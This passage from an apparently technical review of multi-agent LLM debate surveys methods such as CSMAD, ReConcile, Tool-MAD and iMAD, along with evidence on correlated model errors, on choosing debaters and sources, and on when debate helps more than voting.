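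1. A model writes a plain negation of the claim and a more natural contradiction, for example that chairs with cotton seats wear out fast.
2. A small classifier checks whether the natural version really contradicts the claim. If it does not, the software uses the negation.
3. One instance judges the original claim and another judges its contradiction, both with reasons.
4. If one verdict is "true" and the other "false", the debate ends. If the verdicts match, the instances read each other's reasons and judge again, for up to two rounds.
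5. A judge settles the cases that remain unresolved.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CSMAD scored 84.3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that Gupta and colleagues turned into statements. CFMAD scored 82.3 and ordinary debate 80.5. These are macro-F1 scores, which give true and false statements equal weight. On a separate set of claims about products, CSMAD used about 2,200 tokens per claim, CFMAD 3,100 and ordinary debate 3,200. CSMAD used fewer partly because it needs only two instances and often stops early.

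The quality of the contradiction matters a lot. The model's natural contradictions were correct 78.0% of the time, and the classifier and the fallback raised this to 95.6%. Using only plain negations lowered the BoolQ score to 79.2, below ordinary debate. But natural contradictions often leave a middle ground. If cotton seats are neither durable nor quick to wear out, for example, it is correct to judge both claims false, and there is no conflict to resolve.

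### Weighting and filtering answers

Debate can also fail when one model has the right answer but is outnumbered. A plain vote gives a guess as much weight as a well-founded answer. *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) therefore has each debater give its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. The debaters were ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2.

After the first answers, each debater receives a prompt that groups the explanations by answer and lists each debater's confidence. The prompt also includes human explanations that had led the other models to correct a mistake, as examples of what persuades them. The discussion lasts up to three rounds but stops once all three debaters agree. Software then rescales the confidences and picks the answer with the highest total. If two debaters answer "yes" with rescaled confidences of 0.3 each and one answers "no" with 0.8, "no" wins by 0.8 to 0.6.

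On 100 questions from StrategyQA, which require several steps of everyday reasoning, ReConcile scored 79.0%. The best debate between copies of one model scored 71.3%. Chen and colleagues then removed one feature at a time:

| Version of ReConcile | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 79.0% |
| Without stated confidence | 77.7% |
| Without grouping by answer | 76.7% |
| Without persuasive examples | 74.5% |
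| With three copies of ChatGPT | 72.2% |

In ReConcile, mixing models mattered most, while stated confidence made so little difference that it could be chance. This fits with Du and colleagues' finding that debaters reported high confidence in every answer. The persuasive examples helped more than stated confidence, but they require questions with known answers and human explanations. ReConcile does not depend on them entirely, since it also beat same-model debate by 11.4 points without them on a test of reasoning about dates.

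In large groups, repeated copies of the majority's answer take up most of what each debater reads. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, pass on only selected answers. After each round, another model instance reads all the answers and the majority's choice, then lists by number the answers that differ most from one another and from the majority. Software sends those answers on unchanged, or sends every answer if the list is empty. Each debater also learns which answer the majority gave and how probable each peer's answer was according to the model's token probabilities.

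Nguyen and colleagues tested four small models, with four debaters each, on six sets of questions. The figures are average accuracies.

| Model | Vote without debate | Ordinary debate | Filtered debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

Filtered debate had the best average for every model, but ordinary debate did worse than a simple vote for two of them. The comparison with the vote favors debate, because Nguyen and colleagues reported the better of two rounds for each debate and used fewer answers for the vote.

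It is less clear that filtering helps because it keeps answers that disagree. On arithmetic with Qwen2.5-3B, filtered debate scored 79.7% and ordinary debate 46.3%, but even a filter that kept *similar* answers scored 73.0%. The method saves little computation, since with eight debaters it still passed on between 5.5 and 6.1 answers per round, and the filter made debates about 9% slower on average. Some models don't provide token probabilities, but leaving them out lowered the arithmetic score only to 78.2%.

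### How many debaters and rounds

Motger and colleagues found that most studies of debate let every debater read every answer in full and then take a vote. Researchers adopted this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with alternatives, so the evidence on individual settings is patchy. Much of it also comes from old or small models.

Adding debaters raises the chance that one of them has the right answer. In Du and colleagues' arithmetic test, accuracy rose with each added debater. In Liang and colleagues' translation test, where debaters took opposing sides, human ratings fell from 3.69 out of 5 with two debaters to 3.58 with three and 3.49 with four. Liang and colleagues found that debaters retained less of one another's views as the text grew longer, a problem that should be smaller for current models.

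Correlated errors limit the benefit of adding debaters, however well they handle long text. Nguyen and colleagues express this with a simple formula. If every pair of answers has a correlation of ρ, then N answers are worth as much as

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four debaters are worth 1.6 independent answers and eight are worth 1.8, and no number of debaters is worth more than 2. Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that errors scatter around the truth, which a shared misconception does not. Three debaters are a reasonable start, since they are the fewest that can form a majority against a dissenter. Adding more makes sense mainly if their first answers differ.

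Debaters need a second round to respond to each other, and further rounds give them time to work through a remaining disagreement. Du and colleagues saw gains in arithmetic up to four rounds and almost none after that. ReConcile's accuracy rose from 74.3% before discussion to 77.0% after one exchange and 79.0% after two, then fell slightly to 78.7% after three. CFMAD did best with a single exchange, possibly because the instances drifted from their assigned answers in longer debates. Liang and colleagues found that forcing a debate to continue made translations worse.

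Papers count rounds differently, so their recommendations are easy to misread. Du and colleagues count the first answers as round 1, but ReConcile and *Hear Both Sides* count them as round 0, so "two rounds" can mean either one exchange or two. Starting with one exchange takes the least compute, and a second can follow for questions on which the debaters still disagree.

### What each debater reads

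Full answers let a debater compare derivations line by line, which is how the laundry error was found, but they make the prompt long. Summarising the other answers shortens it, and this improved accuracy when Du and colleagues tried it with many debaters. However, a summary can leave out the step that contains a mistake, or introduce a new mistake.

Small models are especially unreliable at passing on text. When Nguyen and colleagues had the filter copy out the selected answers instead of listing the answers' numbers, Qwen2.5-1.5B's arithmetic score fell from 74.7% to 57.0%, which they attribute to formatting inconsistencies. If a debate needs shorter prompts, choosing whole answers and letting software copy them is safer.

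Another option is to show each debater only some of its peers' answers, which reduces the reading and may slow the spread of an error. It can also keep a correction from reaching a debater that is wrong. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests of ordinary debate, showing only some answers raised average accuracy for three of the four models, by between 0.3 and 4.5 points, and lowered it by 1.9 points for Falcon3-7B. These differences are weak evidence for either option, because the accuracy of single answers from the same models also varied by up to 3.5 points between the two sets of tests.

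### Cooperative or adversarial instructions

With cooperative prompts, debaters agree quickly and are free to accept a good correction, but they may agree too readily. Du and colleagues found GPT-3.5 "agreeable" and compared two versions of the second prompt. One version asked debaters to update their answers based on the other agents' opinions, while the other called those opinions additional advice. With the advice version, debaters held on to their own answers for longer and their final answers were more accurate.

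Adversarial prompts guarantee that a debater will challenge the first answer, but they can also make a debater attack a correct one. Liang and colleagues tested four levels of disagreement on a translation task, from requiring debaters to agree on every point to forbidding them to agree on any. The best results came from telling debaters that they did not have to agree fully because the aim was to find the correct answer. When the prompt forbade agreement, the debaters disagreed 98.8% of the time and the translations were worse.

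Gupta and colleagues compared ordinary debate with Liang and colleagues' method on two datasets and two models. Ordinary debate scored higher in three of the four comparisons. Its largest lead was 71.3 to 66.3 on BoolQ with Qwen3-8B, the smaller model. It scored lower only on scientific claims with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 72.7 to 73.8. Assigning opposing sides is therefore most promising for questions with a tempting wrong answer. When a model's first answer is usually right, a cooperative prompt that allows disagreement is the better default.

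## Choosing the models and giving them evidence

Prompts can make debaters disagree, but useful disagreement depends on what the debaters have learned or read. A debater can correct another's mistake if it has a fact or method the other lacks. If they all have the same gaps, the debate mostly repeats one model's answer while using several times the compute.

### What shared errors cost

Suppose three models each answer 70% of a set of two-option questions correctly, and a majority vote decides the final answer. If their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the vote is right on 78.4% of questions. If the three always err together, the vote is right on 70%, the same as one model.

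Real models fall between these extremes. If the three models share one answer on 60% of questions and answer independently on the rest, the vote is right 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 78.4% = 73.4% of the time. A debate can do better than a vote when a debater who is right persuades the others, but usually at least one debater has to be right first. At least one of the three is right on 97.3% of questions if their errors are independent, but on only 80.9% if they share an answer on 60% of questions.

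Adding models does not solve the problem. A very large group would get nearly all the independent questions right but still only 70% of the shared ones, so its accuracy could not exceed 82%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar result for models whose errors all have the same pairwise correlation. As the group grows, its error rate approaches a fixed limit that may be above zero.

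The share of models that answer a question correctly shows why. If each of N models is right with probability p, and the average correlation between them is ρ, then according to *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) this share has a variance of

p(1 − p) · (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

As N grows, the variance levels off at p(1 − p)ρ. In the example ρ is 0.6, so the variance never falls below 0.126 (a standard deviation of 35 percentage points). However large the group, there will be many questions on which most of its members are wrong.

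### Why similar debaters settle on the first majority

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, explain with a Bayesian model why debate often fails to change a shared answer. They assume that a debater first infers a "latent concept" behind the question, such as the method that solves it or the event it refers to, and then writes an answer that fits. After a debater reads the answers z₁ to zₙ to a question x, its probability for a concept θ is

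P(θ | x, z₁, …, zₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(x | θ) · P(z₁ | θ) · … · P(zₙ | θ)

The first two factors give what the debater would infer alone, and each answer it reads multiplies the result by another factor. Suppose that a debater alone assigns 80% probability to the right concept and 20% to a wrong one. It then reads three answers, each twice as probable under the wrong concept. The odds change from 4:1 to 4:8, and the probability of the right concept drops to 33%. If the three answers come from copies of one model that made the same mistake, they are hardly better evidence than one answer, but the formula still includes a factor for each.

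Estornell and Liu derive three results from this model. As the number of copies of one language model grows, the chance that another round changes the most likely concept approaches zero. As more answers express the same concept, the next answer comes to depend only on that concept, not on the question or the dissenting answers. The more debaters share a misconception, the lower the expected final accuracy.

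The first two results describe very large groups, but most debates have three to six debaters. The model also assumes that the question and the other answers affect a debater's reply only through the concept it infers. That leaves out much of what makes debate useful, such as finding the faulty step in a peer's calculation. Still, an experiment by Estornell and Liu supports the general prediction. They showed debaters 11 answers and varied how many of them were the same randomly chosen answer. The more often that answer appeared, the more likely the debaters were to repeat it.

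They propose three changes to the answers that debaters pass on between rounds:

- Diversity pruning keeps the answers that differ most from one another, so that repeated answers count for less.
- Quality pruning keeps the answers closest in meaning to the question.
- Misconception refutation has a model list the errors in each answer, refute them and correct the answer with as few changes as possible.

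Nobody can compute the concept probabilities of a real model, so the two pruning methods compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The methods work poorly for arithmetic because most calculations have similar embeddings. Similarity to the question is also a doubtful sign of quality, since a false answer can be as relevant as a true one.

Estornell and Liu tested all three changes together with six debaters and ten rounds. Their tests included BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that CSMAD's designers also used.

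| Debaters | BoolQ, ordinary debate | BoolQ, with changes | Arithmetic, ordinary debate | Arithmetic, with changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six GPT-3.5 | 84% | 85% | 88% | 93% |
| Six Mistral 7B | 82% | 85% | 19% | 18% |
| Three of each | 83% | 87% | 56% | 68% |

On BoolQ, where each model scored 80% alone, the mixed team with the three changes did best. On arithmetic, GPT-3.5 scored 53% alone and Mistral scored 13%. Replacing half of the GPT-3.5 debaters with Mistral lowered the accuracy of ordinary debate by 32 points. The changes helped in most cases, but refutation uses more model calls than ordinary debate, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation.

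### How similar different models are

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

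Kim, Garg and colleagues found that pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often than other pairs. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after controlling for company and, where known, size and architecture. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong option can attract models that have little else in common, but shared errors make a vote less reliable whatever their cause.

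Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) later found the same pattern in newer models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, they gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without search. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, above the models' average of 74.6% but below each of the four best models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%.

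A model's developer was a poor predictor of its answers. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. A few of the hardest questions were faulty or referred to a document the models did not have, so some of the shared errors were due more to the test than to the models.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answer but that voting cannot recover it. That figure is weaker evidence of knowledge than it appears, because if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

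In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the earlier formula for the effective number of independent answers to nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent votes. Five models would have been worth almost 2. On two related datasets, the nine were worth 2.4 and 2.5.

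The best single model matched or beat the nine-model vote on all three datasets, with the largest gap at 84.2% to 77.7%. Even unanimous answers were wrong 9% of the time on the main dataset. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

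Two other studies report even less independence, but both figures need care:

- *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models were worth 1.6 independent ones. Its calculation counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, so it probably overstates how many errors they shared.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Any surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction, though, and the human range comes from a different study.

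Giving some models more weight than others helps only a little when the models share errors. The weighting methods that Kohli tested closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, even when they could use the correct answers. *WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) builds a related method into mixed-model debates about problems that include images. Some models propose solutions, others check them, and software estimates each model's error rate from the pattern of agreement. Accuracy was 2% to 7% higher than with other debate set-ups. But the method assumes that models err independently and favours those that agree with the majority, so it could reinforce an error that most of them share.

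Someone choosing debaters can measure how often the models get the same questions wrong, using test questions like the ones they will debate. Suppose two models each get 40 of 200 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 8 questions, leaving 32 of the first model's errors that the second could correct. If both were wrong on 35, the second could correct only 5.

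### Pooling answers from well-matched models

Combining different models can still help when they are about equally good. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) extended self-consistency and semantic entropy to groups of models. The software splits 40 samples evenly among the models, then takes the vote and computes the entropy over all 40.

Pooling samples from different models can expose errors that repeated samples from one model miss. If one model gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened in all 20 of its samples, and another gives 1937 in all 20, each model's answers have an entropy of zero. The pooled answers have an entropy of 0.69 (ln 2). The vote is tied, but the conflict shows that at least one model is wrong.

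Till and colleagues drew their groups from 15 models with 6 to 141 billion weights and tested them on 11 tasks, mostly multiple-choice exams. They focused on 586 groups whose members performed well and similarly on a separate set of questions. In 92% of these groups, a vote over 40 samples pooled from the group was more accurate than taking all 40 from its best model. Pooled entropy also separated right from wrong answers better than the best single model's entropy in 92% of groups.

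The average gain in accuracy over the best model was only 1.3% of its score, or about one percentage point for a model that scores 75%. The gain over the group's median model was 3.7%, which matters more to someone who doesn't know in advance which model is best for the task. The 586 groups are not independent tests, because they are all drawn from the same 15 models and overlap heavily.

The pooled method often cost less than 40 samples from the best model, because some samples came from cheaper models. The method still needs 40 answers per question, so it is cheap only compared with other methods that sample heavily. The models do not read each other's answers, which avoids the cost of a debate, but no model can correct another's mistake.

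Groups chosen without regard to strength did worse. When Till and colleagues required only that members be similar in ability, 68% of groups detected errors better than their best member. Weak models gave scattered wrong answers even when the group was right, which raised the entropy and caused false alarms.

These results seem to conflict with the studies in which a panel failed to beat its best member, but the methods differed. Kohli and Manrique's team gave every model one vote regardless of strength, while Till's team selected well-matched groups and drew many answers from each model. Till's team also found that strong models gained more from pooling than weak ones, despite the evidence that strong models share more errors. They suggest that a strong model is more likely to repeat its own wrong answer, which makes a second model more valuable. Tan's study of repeated errors supports that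 explanation, but it is unclear which effect is larger in the newest models.

### When a weaker model harms the group

A model can lower a group's accuracy even if its errors are independent of the other models' errors. Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time votes with two weaker models, and all three err independently. If the weaker models are each right 80% of the time, the majority vote is right 92.8% of the time. If they are each right 70% of the time, the vote is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the strong model alone. The break-even point is 75%. If the two added models always agree with each other, they decide every vote, so adding them helps only if they are more than 90% accurate.

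The same trade-off affects systems that write a new answer instead of voting. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang et al., 2024) describes a system that arranges models in layers, with each model reading all the answers from the previous layer. A version with only open-source models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. A GPT-4-based judge compares each answer on this test with a reference answer, so the score measures the judge's preference and only indirectly whether the answers are true.

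Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the variety of models caused the improvement. They compared a two-layer mixture of six models with Self-MoA, which takes all six answers from the best one, and used the same synthesizer for both. The mixture scored 59.1% and Self-MoA 65.7%. The best model alone scored 53.1% and the other five scored between 25.4% and 43.9%, so five of the mixture's six answers came from weaker models.

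The differences were smaller on tests with checkable answers. Li and colleagues used three small models, one each for general questions, code and mathematics. They compared 13 mixtures of these models against six samples from whichever model was best on each test.

| Test | Best model, one answer | Best mixture | Self-MoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| Code (CRUX) | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
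| Mathematics (MATH) | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% |

Self-MoA beat every mixture, but on mathematics it scored lower than a single answer from the mathematics model. The synthesizer was the general-purpose model, which is much worse at mathematics. When the best model for each test also synthesized the answers, the mathematics score rose to 69.8%.

Self-MoA requires knowing which model is best for each question. When Li and colleagues combined the tests into one task in which each model was best at a part, two mixtures beat Self-MoA, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. Mixing is therefore most useful when the questions vary, the models have different strengths and no one can tell beforehand which model to use. When one model is clearly best, extra samples from it are usually a better use of money than answers from weaker models.

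### Mixed teams in debate

A weaker model might do less harm in a debate than in a vote, because the stronger debaters can explain why it is wrong. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng tested this in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) with open-weight models of 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. Their standard debate has three debaters and three rounds, which produces nine answers. As an equal-budget control, they took a vote among nine independent answers.

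Debate among copies of one model beat a single answer but not the nine-answer vote. The figures are averages over 23 models, each answering 100 questions per task.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

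The only difference larger than chance would explain was on CommonsenseQA, where voting scored higher than debate. Voting and debate used the same number of written answers, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens and took 1.6 times as long because debaters also read each other's answers.

Debate overturned a wrong first-round majority 63.7% of the time in mixed teams and 42.9% of the time in same-model teams. This gap would be expected if copies of a model share stable errors, but mixed teams also have an easier task when two weak models outvote a strong one. These percentages leave out cases where debate overturned a correct majority. Overall, debaters went from wrong to right on 7.6% of answers and from right to wrong on 4.0%.

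Debate still did not beat a vote over the same models. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine independent answers, three from each member. Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%. The gap was almost the same on a second set of questions. A likely reason is that the vote uses nine independent answers, whereas a debate has only three before its members begin to influence each other.

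The accuracy of a team depended mainly on how strong its members were.

| Team | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong models | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| Two strong, one weak | 91.7% | 92.2% |
| One strong, two weak | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Three weak models | 75.6% | 76.7% |

Debate had a small but statistically reliable lead only in the all-strong teams, so frontier models, which are far stronger than any in the study, might gain more from debate. Weighting each vote by the model's accuracy on the first set of questions increased the vote's lead on the second set from 0.93 to 1.35 points, so a user who has test results for each model can improve a vote at no extra cost.

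Simpler ways to make copies of one model differ did not work. Ferreira and colleagues gave debaters personas, from meticulous experts to a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Debates between the most varied personas scored 73.9% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 78.3% without personas, and debates between near-identical personas scored even lower. A persona changes how a model writes but adds nothing to what it has learned. Using a different temperature for each sample changed the accuracy of a vote by less than half a point.

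In biographies of computer scientists, 54.6% of the checkable claims were true when one model wrote alone, 55.6% after a debate and 64.6% across nine independent biographies. The small difference between the first two figures suggests that debate did little to reduce false claims in longer texts. The third figure is hard to compare with them because it pools the claims from nine texts without producing one biography a reader could use.

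Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that can make debate look worse than it is. Some reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens per turn, and the growing transcript can exceed the context window, the most text a model can process at once. The model then returns an empty answer, which the software marks as wrong. In one case, Qwen3.5-27B scored 24% on GPQA with a 16,000-token window and 82% with a 131,000-token window. They corrected this fault before producing the results above, but anyone running a long debate should check for empty answers in the last round.

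### Evidence from outside the models

Documents can supply a fact that none of the debaters has learned, and they can make copies of one model differ in a useful way. In retrieval, software searches a collection or the web and adds the results to a prompt. The simplest design retrieves documents once, before the debate begins. According to *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 debate method MADKE works this way. Its pool of documents stays fixed, so if the first search misses the relevant passage, the debaters cannot look for it later.

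Tool-MAD gives each debater a different source and lets it search again in every round. It checks whether a claim is true as follows:

1. One debater searches a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the web. Each writes its own query and receives three documents.
2. Each debater explains whether its documents support the claim, refute it or do not settle it.
3. A model scores each answer for faithfulness, the share of its statements that the documents support, and for relevance to the claim.
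4. If the debaters agree and their scores are high enough, the debate ends. The thresholds are 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for relevance.
5. Otherwise each debater reads the other's answer, rewrites its query if necessary, searches again and gives a new answer.
6. After three rounds without an acceptable agreement, a judge decides from the whole exchange and the average scores.

The new queries can be more precise than the first. In one debate about who owned the *Trinidad and Tobago Guardian*, the first query, on the newspaper's ownership history, retrieved only part of the answer. A later query, on the relationship between the companies Guardian Media Limited and ANSA McAL, retrieved documents that described the chain of ownership.

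Jeong and colleagues tested the method on four sets of 200 claims. The figures below are average accuracies.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47.0% | 58.4% |
| One model with retrieval | 44.0% | 56.4% |
| Debate without retrieval | 52.9% | 45.9% |
| MADKE | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| Tool-MAD | 71.0% | 74.0% |

Tool-MAD led MADKE by 3 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 17.5 points with Llama. A small lead on a single set of 200 claims is weak evidence that one method is better. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, Tool-MAD scored 73.0% (95% confidence interval 67% to 79%) on FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, and MADKE scored 72.0%.

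To see where the gain came from, Jeong and colleagues ran the same debate with GPT-4o-mini and changed only the sources. Averaged over the four sets of claims, the results were:

| First debater's source | Second debater's source | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 51.8% |
| Web | None | 55.1% |
| Wikipedia | None | 61.1% |
| Web | Web | 62.9% |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 63.3% |
| Wikipedia | Web | 71.0% |

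Giving both debaters the same kind of source accounts for about 11 of the 19 points gained, and giving them different sources accounts for the other 8. Letting the debaters change their search query matters much less. When they had to keep using the original claim as their query, accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points, and on one set it did not fall.

None of this shows how much the debate itself contributed. Two debaters that each receive three documents in each of three rounds can read up to 18 documents from two sources. The right comparison is a single model that reads everything both debaters found and answers several times, with the final answer chosen by vote. The single model in Jeong and colleagues' test used only the Wikipedia collection. It did worse than the same model without any documents, often because the documents it retrieved were irrelevant or incomplete, so its result is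 a poor measure of what good retrieval can do alone. In Hu's test with pairs of scientists, adding both profiles to the prompt removed most errors without any debate.

Retrieval can also introduce errors. A high faithfulness score means that an answer matches its documents, but the documents may be false or out of date. In one Tool-MAD debate, a web search found that the police chief named in a claim had recently died, which made the claim false, but the dataset still marked it as true. Retrieval doesn't guarantee good results in specialised fields either. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions normally answered yes, no or maybe, Tool-MAD scored 29.0%, MADKE 21.5% and debate without retrieval 22.5%, all below the 33% or so expected from guessing randomly among three answers.

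For factual questions, one model with good documents from more than one source is therefore the first thing to try. If a debate follows, the debaters should quote the passages they rely on so that the others can check the evidence as well as the conclusion. Giving each debater a different source makes most sense when the sources are too long for one prompt or are likely to conflict.

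## When to debate, when to stop and which answer to keep

Even with well-chosen models and good documents, debate changes the result on only a minority of questions, and some changes are for the worse. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on the same questions with and without a debate in which two debaters argued opposite sides before a moderator. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, debate changed 11.9% of answers from wrong to right and 6.6% from right to wrong. It didn't affect whether the remaining 81.5% were right, yet it used six times as many tokens.

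Accuracy was 76.6% without debate and 81.9% with debate on every question. It would be 88.5% if someone could tell in advance which 11.9% of questions would benefit and debate only those.

### Predicting from a first answer

iMAD tries to make that prediction from one answer:

1. The model answers with its reasoning, argues for a plausible alternative, then chooses between them and states its confidence in each.
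2. Software extracts 41 features from the question and the reply, such as the number of hedging words, the number of nouns and how readable the text is.
3. A small neural network turns the features and the stated confidence into a score from 0 to 1.
4. If the score is below 0.7, a debate follows. Otherwise the system keeps the answer.

Fan and colleagues trained the network on one set of biomedical questions and one set of questions about images, and used neither for testing. Training penalised scoring a wrong answer too high twice as heavily as scoring a right answer too low by the same amount. The training labels recorded only whether the first answer was right, not whether debate would have corrected it. The method therefore relies on the assumption that debate can correct hesitant errors but seldom confident ones.

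The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets.

| Method | MedQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 76.6% (653) | 86.8% (764) | 71.3% (618) |
| Vote over five | 77.3% (3,482) | 88.2% (3,772) | 74.5% (3,622) |
| Debate every time | 81.9% (4,034) | 89.5% (3,348) | 76.4% (3,446) |
| iMAD | 82.0% (1,300) | 89.2% (1,010) | 84.8% (1,025) |

Across these and three tests with images, iMAD used 57% to 70% fewer tokens than debating every question. The paper's headline saving of 92% is relative to a design that uses many more tokens, in which five debaters work in subgroups.

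The gain on GSM8K is large because debate there corrected 19.1% of answers and spoiled 14.0%. iMAD debated only 22% of the questions, including most of those that debate could correct and few of those it would spoil. The result may not carry over to other set-ups. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy of 71.3% is low for school mathematics, since the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scores about 91% alone in other tests. Fan and colleagues capped each reply at 512 tokens, which may have caused some of the errors that debate then corrected.

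On MMLU, iMAD missed about half of the errors that debate would have corrected. Fan and colleagues explain that wrong answers to short factual questions often sound fluent and confident, with few signs of hesitation. Many hallucinations are like this, so iMAD is less promising for them than for faulty reasoning.

Other methods rely only on the model's confidence. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, a model first works alone, and helpers challenge its reasoning only if its confidence is low. This matched or beat full debate on mathematics, science and knowledge tests, often with less than a tenth of the computation. Fan and colleagues had less success with DOWN, an earlier method of this kind, which scored 79.2% on MedQA and 72.6% on GSM8K when they used its recommended threshold without adjusting it for each test.

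The threshold can greatly affect accuracy. *CascadeDebate* (2026) describes a system that passes difficult questions to larger models, holds debates along the way and sends whatever remains to human experts. Adjusting its thresholds during use raised accuracy by 21% to 52% in relative terms, compared with fixed thresholds.

### Using disagreement to decide

Disagreement between a few sampled answers is another signal that takes little compute to obtain, and it needs no trained classifier. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested it with two small models on 300 MuSiQue questions, which require combining facts from several supplied passages. They compared a vote over three answers with a debate between two debaters and a moderator. The table shows on how many questions debate corrected a wrong vote and on how many it replaced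 a correct vote with a wrong answer.

| Model | Three sampled answers | Questions | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two agree | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | All agree | 98 | 5 | 8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Two agree | 109 | 8 | 16 |
| Ministral 3 8B | All differ | 93 | 14 | 9 |

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi conclude that disagreement identifies questions where debate is safe but not those where it is useful. With Llama, debate spoiled only two answers when all three samples differed, but 31 of its 47 corrections came on questions where at least two samples agreed. A rule that waits for complete disagreement would miss all 31. (The paper's abstract describes those cases as unanimous, but its own table shows that only 17 were.)

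The conclusion about safety is weaker than it looks. When all three answers differ, no answer has a majority. Llama's vote was right on only about 12 of the 74 such questions, so debate had few correct answers to spoil. Ministral's vote was right on about 18 of 93, and debate spoiled half of those. Ministral's debates also spoiled a slightly larger share of questions under complete disagreement (9.7%) than under unanimity (8.2%), although the paper states the opposite. For both models, debate corrected more answers than it spoiled only when all three samples differed.

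Debating only in those cases gave 45.0% accuracy with Llama, compared with 43.7% for debating every time. With Ministral it gave 50.7%, compared with 49.0% for always voting. Both gains could be due to chance, and both results are far below the 56.0% and 58.0% that always choosing correctly between voting and debating would have given. At the prices in the study, this rule, which votes on every question and debates a quarter of them, costs about a third less than debating them all.

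Asking the model to criticise its unanimous answers did not reveal which were wrong. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi had Llama give one reason why each of its 127 unanimous answers might be wrong, then say whether to keep or change it. Llama chose to change all 127, including 66 that were right. The wording of the prompt may have pushed it towards "change", but either way its decisions did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. iMAD also makes the model criticise its answer, but it uses the wording of the criticism as well as the model's final choice.

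Without a trained classifier, a reasonable default is to sample three answers and debate only if they all differ. If unanimous errors are a serious concern, querying a different model or searching for evidence is a better use of the budget than drawing more samples.

### When to stop

A fixed number of rounds is the simplest stopping rule, and it makes the amount of computation predictable. Stopping as soon as the debaters agree saves computation on easy questions, but it also ends the debate immediately if they all start with the same wrong answer. *SID* (2025) instead lets a debate end early when signals from the model's own text generation show high confidence. It also shortens the text that debaters exchange.

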